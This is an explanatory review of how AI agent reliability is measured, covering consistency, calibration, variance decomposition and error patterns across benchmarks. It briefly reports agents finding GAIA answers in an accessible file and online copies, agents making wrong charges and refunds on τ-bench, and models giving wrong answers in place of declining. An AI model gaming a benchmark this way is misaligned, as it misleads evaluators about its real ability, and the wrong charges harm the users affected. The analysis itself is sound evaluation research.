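Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' public dashboard, says the final version of the study also corrected two problems in the preprint. The old formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree. Under the new formula, four successes out of five score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04. In the preprint's tests, agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they could access and in online copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both, so the preprint's figures are not comparable with the final ones.

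### Results

Accuracy rose steadily with newer models, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the dashboard. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

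Consistency improved little. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents repeated the same mix of actions more consistently (0.77 to 0.90) than the same order (0.58 to 0.78), which the authors call a "what but not when" pattern. But the two metrics measure distance differently, so the size of this gap doesn't mean much.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

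On GAIA, each agent's consistency mostly either rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. Some agents were most consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they kept failing them. The researchers had thought that consistency might be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents should nearly always pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones.

**Predictability** improved mainly in calibration, which got noticeably better in recent models, especially the Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and got worse in some of the newest models. Averaged over both benchmarks, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.50 is no better than chance. Many agents' confidence could therefore predict how often they would succeed, but not which tasks they had failed.

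**Robustness** scores were near the maximum for faults and changes of environment. Agents differed more in how well they handled reworded requests, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The paper calls it odd that agents can handle technical failures yet have trouble with a rephrased request.

The fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only 10.5% of the faults would remain after all three retries, or about 2% of all tool calls. An agent that made 20 calls per run would face a lasting fault in only about a third of its runs.

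**Safety** also improved. GPT-5.5 has a compliance score of 0.94 on τ-bench, compared with 0.36 for the much older Claude 3 Haiku, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* and *Claude 3 Haiku* pages. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 corresponds to an average severity of 0.60, above the 0.50 the study assigns to a medium violation.

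### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy", but several of them depend on accuracy by construction. A weak relation between reliability and accuracy is therefore less clear evidence of two dimensions than it would be if the metrics were strictly independent.

#### The floor under outcome consistency

Let a be an agent's mean accuracy. Outcome consistency is an average of squares, and an average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average. Therefore

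outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)²

An agent sits exactly on this floor if it has the same success rate on every task, as the erratic system does.

| Mean accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.16 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.36 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.64 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.81 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.96 |

An agent with either 95% or 5% accuracy therefore scores at least 0.81, however erratic it is.

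One way to allow for this is to ask how far an agent has come from its floor toward 1:

adjusted consistency = (outcome consistency − floor) / (1 − floor)

This score equals 1 for a steady system and 0 for an erratic one, at any accuracy between 0 and 100%. With only five runs, chance raises the erratic system's expected score to about 0.2. Using this score changes the order of three agents on τ-bench. The third set of figures comes from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page.

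| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Floor | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest raw score but falls behind GPT-5.2 after the adjustment. With 26 tasks, the raw scores have standard errors of around 0.07, so the order of these two models could easily be due to chance.

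GAIA has more tasks and gives clearer results. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, ties with three others for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Its floor is 0.55, so much of that score comes from failing most of the time. The other three have accuracies between 69% and 79% and adjusted scores of 0.76 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the least accurate agent.

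However, low accuracy doesn't explain every high score. Another agent solved only 25.7% of the GAIA tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.82, far above its floor of 0.24. Its adjusted score of 0.76 matches that of the most accurate agent, which solved 79.2%, while an agent that solved 62.8% had an adjusted score of only 0.57. These cases are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always come with higher consistency in current agents.

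Across all 15 agents on GAIA, accuracy correlates with raw outcome consistency at 0.31 and with adjusted consistency at 0.52. The adjustment strengthens the correlation because it removes the credit weak agents get for failing repeatedly. Measurement error explains little of the gap between 0.52 and a perfect correlation. With 165 tasks, the consistency scores have a standard error of about 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.10 across agents, and Spearman's correction for error of that size raises the correlation only to about 0.55. The small number of agents is a bigger problem, because with only 15, the 95% interval around 0.52 runs from about 0.01 to 0.82.

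So accuracy and consistency seem to be related but distinct. But accuracy reflects more than breadth. An agent can become more accurate on GAIA by solving new kinds of task, solving harder ones, or making fewer slips on tasks it could already do. Making fewer slips is a gain in reliability, which would raise the correlation between accuracy and consistency.

#### Calibration that improves by itself

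The predictability scores depend on accuracy even more directly. If an agent reports 90% confidence after every task and succeeds 30% of the time, its calibration score is 0.40 and its Brier score is 0.43. If a better version succeeds 80% of the time and still always reports 90%, those scores rise to 0.90 and 0.83. But its confidence still doesn't distinguish successes from failures, so its discrimination stays at chance.

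Calibration on τ-bench may have improved because success rates rose nearly to the level of the models' stated confidence, which hardly changed. Calibration scores were 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. If each model's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, which fits the finding that every agent was overconfident on τ-bench, each model's average stated confidence was between 87% and 91%.

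This doesn't explain all the progress in calibration. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, and a model that always reported 90% confidence would not have been underconfident at that level of accuracy. But a higher calibration score is weak evidence of better self-knowledge unless discrimination also improves.

#### The overall score

The dashboard's figures for the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks, give these correlations with accuracy:

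| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

The overall score therefore ranks the agents in nearly the same order as accuracy does, mostly because it includes the Brier score. This is compatible with the study's main finding, that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, because a correlation doesn't depend on how steeply one measure rises with the other. Agents with 10 points more accuracy had, on average, only about 0.026 more overall reliability, so a chart of reliability over time looks flat even though the two are correlated.

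The flat line is thus not evidence of a separate dimension. It is flat partly because most robustness scores were already above 0.90 and had little room to rise. The separate metrics, especially consistency and discrimination, are better evidence. Robustness has the lowest correlation of all, at 0.31, but that figure is hard to interpret because bunching near the maximum limits how strongly scores can correlate with anything.

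### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary because a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is also perfectly calibrated if it always claims certainty.

They accept this for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" below that. They also expect researchers to keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve, so accuracy will stay well below 100%. Developers can identify and exclude the tasks that a consistent agent always fails, but they can't do this for an inconsistent agent whose failures keep changing. An agent that scores high on a benchmark may also do much worse when users phrase the same requests differently.

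The minimum possible outcome consistency rises quickly with accuracy, which leaves less room for agents to differ. At 95% accuracy, outcome consistency can only vary between 0.81 and 1, which seems to support the objection. But pass^5 can still range from 0.95 for a steady agent to 0.77 for an erratic one, meaning that the steady agent would fail at least once in five runs on 5% of the tasks and the erratic one on 23%. At 99% accuracy, the figures are 1% and 5%, a difference that still matters to a company that runs the same job thousands of times.

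On a fixed set of tasks, the two converge as accuracy approaches 100%. The objection doesn't hold for systems that people keep applying to new and harder work, because accuracy falls again on that work and both kinds of failure return.

A second objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. For example, someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. The paper answers that users can leave out or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose.

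### Consistent behavior and correct answers

Agents may also vary in how they do a task. Mehta looked at whether an agent that takes the same steps each time is more likely to be right. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer.

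Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

| Model | Correct when consistent | Correct when inconsistent | Gap on easy questions (points) | Correlation after allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 16.5 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 6.8 | −0.16 |
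| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 11.2 | −0.16 |

The first two columns show large gaps for every model. Question difficulty could explain these gaps without any direct link between inconsistency and correctness, since hard questions may lead to both wandering searches and wrong answers. Mehta therefore rated each question's difficulty by how often the four models got it right. Among the 132 easy questions, the gaps shrank to between −0.5 and 16.5 points. The last column gives the correlation between inconsistency and correctness with difficulty held constant. It remained clear for Gemini and was small but statistically significant for GPT-5 and Llama. It disappeared for Claude, which Mehta attributes to Claude having few inconsistent failures.

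On the hard questions, three of the four gaps reversed, and consistent behavior went with wrong answers. About 30% of those wrong answers were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The other 70% were real errors, in which an agent took the same path to the same wrong answer. With a more lenient scoring rule, none of the gaps were negative.

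The difficulty control is imperfect in two ways. Each model's own answers make up a quarter of the rating, so holding the rating constant also removes some of the differences the analysis is meant to explain. An average over four models is also a crude measure of difficulty, so some of difficulty's influence probably remains. The safest reading is that difficulty explains much of the link between consistent behavior and correctness, and all of it for at least one model.

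#### Voting and abstaining

Mehta's data are also relevant to whether majority voting can change consistency without changing accuracy. With three runs per vote, a 70% success rate on a task rises to 78%, and a 30% success rate falls to 22%. If these two kinds of task are equally common, average accuracy stays the same.

When Mehta simulated this kind of voting, accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. In earlier research, voting over separate chains of reasoning on single-step problems had raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points. Mehta attributes the smaller gain to early wrong steps that commit an agent to a wrong path, so its runs tend to share the same error. Consistent wrong answers made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, and Llama gained the most from voting.

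Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, three of the models answered only 54 to 62% of the questions but got 87 to 88% of those right, 6 to 14 points better than on single runs. Gemini improved by about one point. Agreement between runs also predicted failure better than the models' own confidence ratings. On Rabanser and colleagues' discrimination scale, agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models that Mehta compared, while the ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55.

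#### Agents that call tools

Software agents often work by calling tools with specific settings, such as a calendar function with a date and a guest list. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office-style tasks and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between repeated runs came from the models.

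The models were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. The settings they passed to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered both figures.

Only similarity in the choice and order of tools was related to success. When it was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Variation in the settings was not significantly related to correctness, since an agent can word a search or an email in many acceptable ways.

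The scoring probably inflates the first result. A run counted as correct only if the agent used every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one would automatically be both less consistent and less often correct. The comparison also mixes easy and hard tasks without a control like Mehta's.

Yagubyan's results do support Rabanser and colleagues' observation about model size. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 for tool order and GPT-4.1 scored 0.91, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.87. In both pairs, the smaller model's settings were also more stable. The differences in tool order are well within the margin of error, so the smaller models may not be more consistent than the larger ones, but the results don't suggest that they are less consistent.

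#### Repeats and rankings

Run-to-run variation can also change which model looks best. Mehta estimates that a single run per question puts models in the wrong order 29% of the time. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeated more than 100 short everyday tests once a day in the second half of August 2026. The top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, frequently swapped places. Some daily changes may reflect updates by the companies that run the models, a problem that repeating the tests within a single day would largely avoid. Separating the variation due to the run from the variation due to the model or the task requires a different kind of analysis.

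### When the score stays the same but the actions change

Outcome consistency records only whether each run passed or failed, so it can miss large changes in what an agent does. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues studied agents that request tests and medications in a simulated hospital records system (*Same Patient, Different Order*, 2026). They ran two small open models on 50 tasks, five times each at two temperatures, and compared the orders the agents tried to place.

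With the larger model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed at least one order in 43 of the 50 tasks. In all 43, the orders differed between repeated runs of the same task. In 26 of these, the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, a medical code, a dose or a recorded value changed between runs.

The benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, even though the orders differed. Outcome consistency would give each of these tasks a perfect score of 1. Because the model passed only 18% of its runs overall, its outcome consistency could not be lower than 0.41.

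Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that they have shown only that this can happen, not how common it is. Their models were small and compressed to run on a hospital's own computers, and leading models might vary much less. But the problem is greatest for agents that fail often, because pass-or-fail scoring counts every failure the same.

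## Splitting score variation into model, task and run

A single test result depends on which model took the test, which task it faced and how that particular run went. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation in a set of scores. For model m, task t and run r, it writes the score as

Xₘₜᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₜ + γₘₜ + εₘₜᵣ

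Here μ is the average of all the scores, α is how far the model is above or below that average, and β is how easy the task is. The term γ is how much better or worse the model does on this task than expected from its overall level and the task's difficulty. The last term, ε, is how far this run's score is from the model's usual score on the task. The variances of these terms add up to the total variance in scores if the terms are independent, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) assumes when applying the theory to language models.

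Inconsistent models have large ε terms, and models with uneven abilities have large γ terms if the tasks are of different kinds. But γ only captures unevenness relative to other models. If every model fails at one kind of task, those failures count as task difficulty, and γ stays small even though all the models are narrow.

### A worked example

Two models each attempt three tasks four times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

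| Model | Reading | Algebra | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 |

The calculation starts with the run variance, because the other steps have to subtract it.

- Run: only B's reading results vary. Their variance is 1/3, and the other five cells have a variance of zero, so the average is 0.056.
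- Model-by-task: A leads B by 0.5 in reading, 1 in algebra and 0 in coding. These leads have a variance of 0.25. Each lead involves two models, so half of that, 0.125, belongs to each. An average of four runs still contains a quarter of the run variance, or 0.014, and subtracting it leaves 0.111.
- Model: the two models' averages have a variance of 0.125. Each covers three tasks, so it still contains a third of the 0.125 from the previous step. Subtracting that leaves 0.083.
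- Task: the three task averages have a variance of 0.146. Each covers two models, so half of the same 0.125 comes off, which again leaves 0.083.

The total variance is 0.333. The model and the task each account for 25% of it, the model-by-task term for 33% and the run for 17%. With so few models and tasks, these estimates would be very uncertain in practice. Small tables can give negative variance estimates, which analysts usually set to zero.

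In the first run, B passes reading, so A's leads are 0, 1 and 0. In the second run, B fails reading, and the leads are 1, 1 and 0. Either run alone gives a model-by-task variance of 0.167, which is the sum of the true model-by-task part (0.111) and the run part (0.056). An analyst with only one result per model and task can't separate the two parts, and so can't distinguish uneven ability from inconsistency.

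The same variances show how well the models' averages would hold up on new tasks and runs. With T tasks and R runs, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model-by-task)/T + σ²(run)/(T × R)]

In the example, G is 0.083/0.125, or 0.67. Ten times as many runs would raise it only to 0.69, while ten times as many tasks would raise it to 0.95. The task variance doesn't appear in G because an easy task helps every model equally. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory, explains that this variance does matter when testing whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

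### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can apply the same idea to a single model. It is the share of the variance in the model's results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + run variance)

An ICC of 1 means the model gets the same result every time it repeats a task. An ICC of 0 means the tasks all have the same success rate, so every difference in the results is due to chance.

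For pass-or-fail tasks, the ICC equals the adjusted consistency score from the previous section. Outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the run variance, and a model with accuracy a has total variance a(1 − a), so both the ICC and the adjusted score equal 1 − (run variance)/(a(1 − a)).

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 GAIA questions. The last column below is calculated from the paper's ICC and between-question variance.

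| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.043 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 |

Mustahsan and colleagues take GPT-5's higher ICC on the hardest questions as a sign that it is more consistent as well as more accurate than GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5's results vary between runs more than twice as much. GPT-4o nearly always fails these questions, which leaves little room for variation, and its few successes are mostly luck. Run variance is the better measure of how often a result will change, while the ICC is better for comparing the consistency of models with different accuracies.

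On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of eight models (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.50). Accuracy and ICC correlate at −0.28 across those eight models, and at 0.44 across seven models on a 50-question sample of GAIA. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

The published ICCs are also slightly too high when there are few runs, because they include the run variance left in each question's average. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate falls from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest that better prompts or tools could make an agent more consistent without changing its accuracy, which would causally separate the two, but they don't test this.

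### Question sampling and answer sampling

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the uncertainty in a benchmark score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. For one model, these are the between-task and run variances used to calculate the ICC.

Wang mainly studies the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. Subtracting one score from the other removes the question's general difficulty, β. The remaining data noise is the variation in one model's lead from question to question. This variation comes from γ, and the prediction noise comes from ε.

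Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems that the models answered about 1,000 times each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, which makes its variance less than a quarter as large. So when two models with similar scores disagree about a MATH500 problem in a single run, the cause is more often chance than a lasting difference in what they can solve.

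The balance between data noise and prediction noise depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose their words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8. The total was about the same at both settings, so a single run would not have shown the change.

The model-by-task part of the variance may be larger across benchmarks than across questions within one benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of supporting software. The model-by-benchmark term accounted for about 59% of the variance. Each score was an average over many questions, so little of this was run variation. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. A different choice of benchmarks could therefore change the models'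 ranking considerably, but five models are too few to say how much.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models up to 30 times on six benchmarks. They attribute 73.3% of the variance in item scores to identified factors, with repeats accounting for only 0.6% of the variance, and conclude that rerun noise does not drive the variation. But their repeat term only captures a whole run going better or worse than usual. If a model gains one item and loses another, its run average stays the same and the changes fall into the unexplained 26.7%. Once the equation includes the model, the item and their interaction, that remainder is mostly ε, so run variation accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

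The paper also gives each model a score for unevenness across benchmarks and another for variation between runs. These scores should be direct evidence on how breadth and consistency are related, but the paper's text and results table contradict each other. According to the text, the two scores move in opposite directions across models, while in the table they rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The run scores in the table are also larger than the unevenness scores for every model, which the paper's formulas nearly rule out. The published figures therefore don't settle how breadth and consistency are related, though the underlying data still could.

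### Breadth and repeatability across rewordings

Agreement between runs of one prompt doesn't show how a model would handle a different wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other harmless changes to benchmark questions, and found that these changes accounted for up to half the variance in a model's results. They ran each version once, so this figure also includes variation between runs and is an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

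Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, come closest to measuring breadth and reliability together. For each question, they calculate A, the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. They then split the average of A into two factors:

effective breadth B = (mean of A)² / mean of A²

repeatability D = mean of A² / mean of A

The mean of A is B times D. D, the repeatability, is the chance that a model will answer one wording of a question correctly, given that it answered another wording correctly. If the steady and erratic systems from the previous section behaved the same way across wordings as across runs, the steady one would have B = 0.7 and D = 1, and the erratic one would have B = 1 and D = 0.7.

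The experiment tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with at least five wordings per question. In 118 pairs of models, the average scores were within two points of each other. In about half of these pairs, one model was more likely to get at least one of five wordings right and the other was more likely to get all five right. The largest gap was between two versions of Llama on MMLU. Their averages were almost equal, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points better at getting all five right and 9.3 points worse at getting at least one right.

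Faghih and colleagues checked that this was more than ordinary variation between runs. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two wordings gave different outcomes more often than two runs of the same wording did. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, outcomes differed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time between runs.

They also measured B and D before and after changes to a model, which addresses the causal question more directly than comparing different models. Moving to the next larger model in a family raised both in 36 of 46 cases. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 models raised both in all 18 comparisons on three of the benchmarks. But on MMLU it lowered repeatability for all six model sizes while increasing breadth for three of them. This suggests that a developer can raise one while lowering the other.

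The cases where breadth and reliability both rose are weaker evidence that they form a single dimension. Neither B nor D can be lower than the mean of A, so a model that averages 93% must score at least 0.93 on both. At any fixed average, a higher B requires a lower D. Breadth here means the spread of successes across the questions in one benchmark, and those questions may all be of the same type.

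### Correcting a correlation for noise

Testing whether breadth and reliability are statistically separable requires a measure of each for many models. An analyst could measure breadth by counting the kinds of task on which a model reaches a pass mark at a set difficulty, and reliability by the model's ICC. To apply Spearman's correction to the correlation between the two measures, the analyst also needs the score reliability of each.

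One way to estimate a score's reliability is to split the data in half, calculate the score on each half, and correlate the two scores across models. Scores based on half the data are noisier than scores based on all of it, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation r between halves into an estimate of the full score's reliability, 2r/(1 + r). *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this method and notes that the correction assumes independent errors.

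Suppose that breadth and reliability correlate at 0.45 across 40 models. The two halves of the breadth measure correlate at 0.80, which gives a score reliability of 0.89. The halves of the reliability measure correlate at 0.45, which gives 0.62. The corrected correlation is

0.45 / √(0.89 × 0.62) = 0.61

The 95% interval around the observed 0.45 runs from 0.16 to 0.67. Dividing both ends by the same number gives a corrected interval from 0.22 to 0.90, which is wide even if the score reliabilities are exactly right. In this example, breadth and reliability would be distinct, but the relation between them could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

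Splitting the runs into halves shows how well a measure would repeat on the same tasks, but the analyst has to split the tasks to find out whether it would hold for other tasks.

#### When both measures come from the same runs

The correction fails if the errors in the two measures are correlated, as they are when both measures come from the same runs. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing a task and attempts it five times. If it passes all five, its average and its outcome consistency are both too high. Over many sets of five runs, the errors in the two measures correlate at 0.97. For a task with a 10% chance of success, the correlation is −0.97, because a lucky pass raises the average but lowers the consistency.

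If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two score reliabilities, the observed correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(ρ₁ρ₂) + r(errors) × √((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂))

If two measures have no true relation, score reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, and errors that correlate at 0.60, their observed correlation is 0.19. Spearman's correction raises it to 0.30, making the false relation look stronger.

In the data of Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy and adjusted consistency on GAIA have a correlation of 0.52. This correlation has this flaw because both measures come from the same five runs. With 165 tasks, the errors are small and probably shift the correlation by no more than about 0.05. The problem would be worse in a study with 20 or 30 tasks.

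An analyst can measure breadth on some runs and reliability on others, so that the error in any one run doesn't affect both measures. Using different tasks for each measure as well prevents a task that happens to suit one model from affecting both.

Even with separate runs, the correction is unsafe when a score reliability is close to zero, because it involves dividing by a small and uncertain number. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proves that the expected squared error can then be infinite. In one of its tests, which correlated two model-based measures of images within each of 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes. The paper proposes correcting only when the score reliabilities are high enough, and limiting the size of the correction.

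Score reliabilities that low do occur. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports an estimated reliability of 0.093 for human ratings averaged by occupation, which would limit their correlation with even an error-free measure to about 0.30 (√0.093).

### Breadth and reliability in one factor model

No published study seems to have fitted a single factor model to both repeated-run measures of reliability and accuracy in many domains. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds eight factors in benchmark scores and reports their reliability in the psychometric sense, which is how closely the tasks within a factor agree with one another rather than how consistent a model is across repeated runs.

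A suitable dataset might record accuracy and consistency in each of four domains. The analyst would compare a single-factor model with one that had separate but correlated factors for accuracy and consistency. Breadth and reliability would be statistically separate if the two-factor model fitted clearly better and the correlation between its factors was well below 1. This conclusion would also require the accuracy factor to reflect breadth and not just skill at harder tasks.

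One obstacle is the number of models. Eight columns give 28 correlations to explain, and many repeated-run studies, including those of Rabanser, Mustahsan, Potatmitis and their colleagues, tested 15 models or fewer. Wang's data are much larger, with more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and settings, but some of those benchmarks have only one answer per question. Accuracy and consistency in each domain must also come from separate runs. Otherwise, shared errors would correlate the two columns for each domain, which could be mistaken for a real relation between the factors.

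## Errors by task difficulty, task length and willingness to guess

A factor model can't yet settle the question, so the broadest evidence comes from where released models make errors. If models became reliable as they became broader, the most capable ones would stop failing on easy questions and short tasks, and would decline questions they couldn't answer.

### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for this in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 by OpenAI (the GPT family), Meta (LLaMA) and the open BigScience project (BLOOM). The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and did practical jobs such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. The researchers used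 15 wordings for each test. They also asked people how likely the average person was to fail, and used the replies to put all five tests on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100.

Larger models in every family got more questions right, but no family had a level of difficulty at which errors disappeared. After discounting lucky guesses on the science test, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It came close to eliminating errors only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

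Models with instruction tuning gave steadier results across the 15 wordings than models without it, but they still made errors on easy questions. This difference is a reason to doubt that reliability is a single quantity.

The study also counted how often models avoided a question instead of answering it. The newer GPT models avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none, but wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. Avoidance rarely rose with difficulty, although it would have if models had declined the questions they were likely to get wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked volunteers to check the models' answers, the volunteers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

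Early models without instruction tuning often produced text that didn't answer the question, and the study counted this as avoidance too. Such text doesn't show that a model recognized the limits of its knowledge, so the fall in avoidance is weaker evidence of lost caution than the paper's title implies. The finding that errors persist on easy questions doesn't depend on how avoidance is counted.

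All of these models are now old, and none used tools or reasoned at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and hand-picked failures can't show how common such errors are. Better evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks. An analysis by METR (2026) found that language models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and that these rare failures matter a great deal in its data.

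### Ability profiles

A single difficulty scale doesn't show why a question is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates every question on 18 separate demands. Eleven are basic abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five are branches of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, a classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowing may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

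A language model followed written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each of 18 demands, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and drew 18 agent characteristic curves for each model, one per demand. They turned each curve into an ability score on the same scale as the demand. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the method predicts failure because the model's second ability is below what the question demands.

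The profiles show breadth more directly than an average does. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step raised other scores, including those for logical reasoning, abstraction and understanding of other minds. Developers can therefore change different parts of the profile using different methods.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to predict its success on individual questions from the demand ratings and the model's past results. On the discrimination measure that Rabanser and colleagues used, the ADeLe Team reports scores of 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.73 to 0.85 for questions from new tasks. The agents' own confidence scored only 0.54 to 0.75. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the tasks were different and a battery that mixes very easy and very hard questions makes prediction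 easier. Still, an outsider who knows what a question demands can often predict a model's errors, which makes the model more dependable in practice even if it can't predict them itself.

More capable models aren't always more predictable. Among the LLaMA models, the predictability score for familiar tasks rose with size, from 0.78 for the smallest to 0.87 for the largest. But o1, OpenAI's later reasoning model, scored 0.85, lower than GPT-4o's 0.88.

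#### Position and slope

Success curves can differ in position, which roughly corresponds to capability in the formal account, or in slope, which roughly corresponds to generality. If all models had the same slope, a single number per model would describe its results on that demand. A second number would be needed only if some models had shallower curves than others, failing more easy questions and answering more hard ones correctly.

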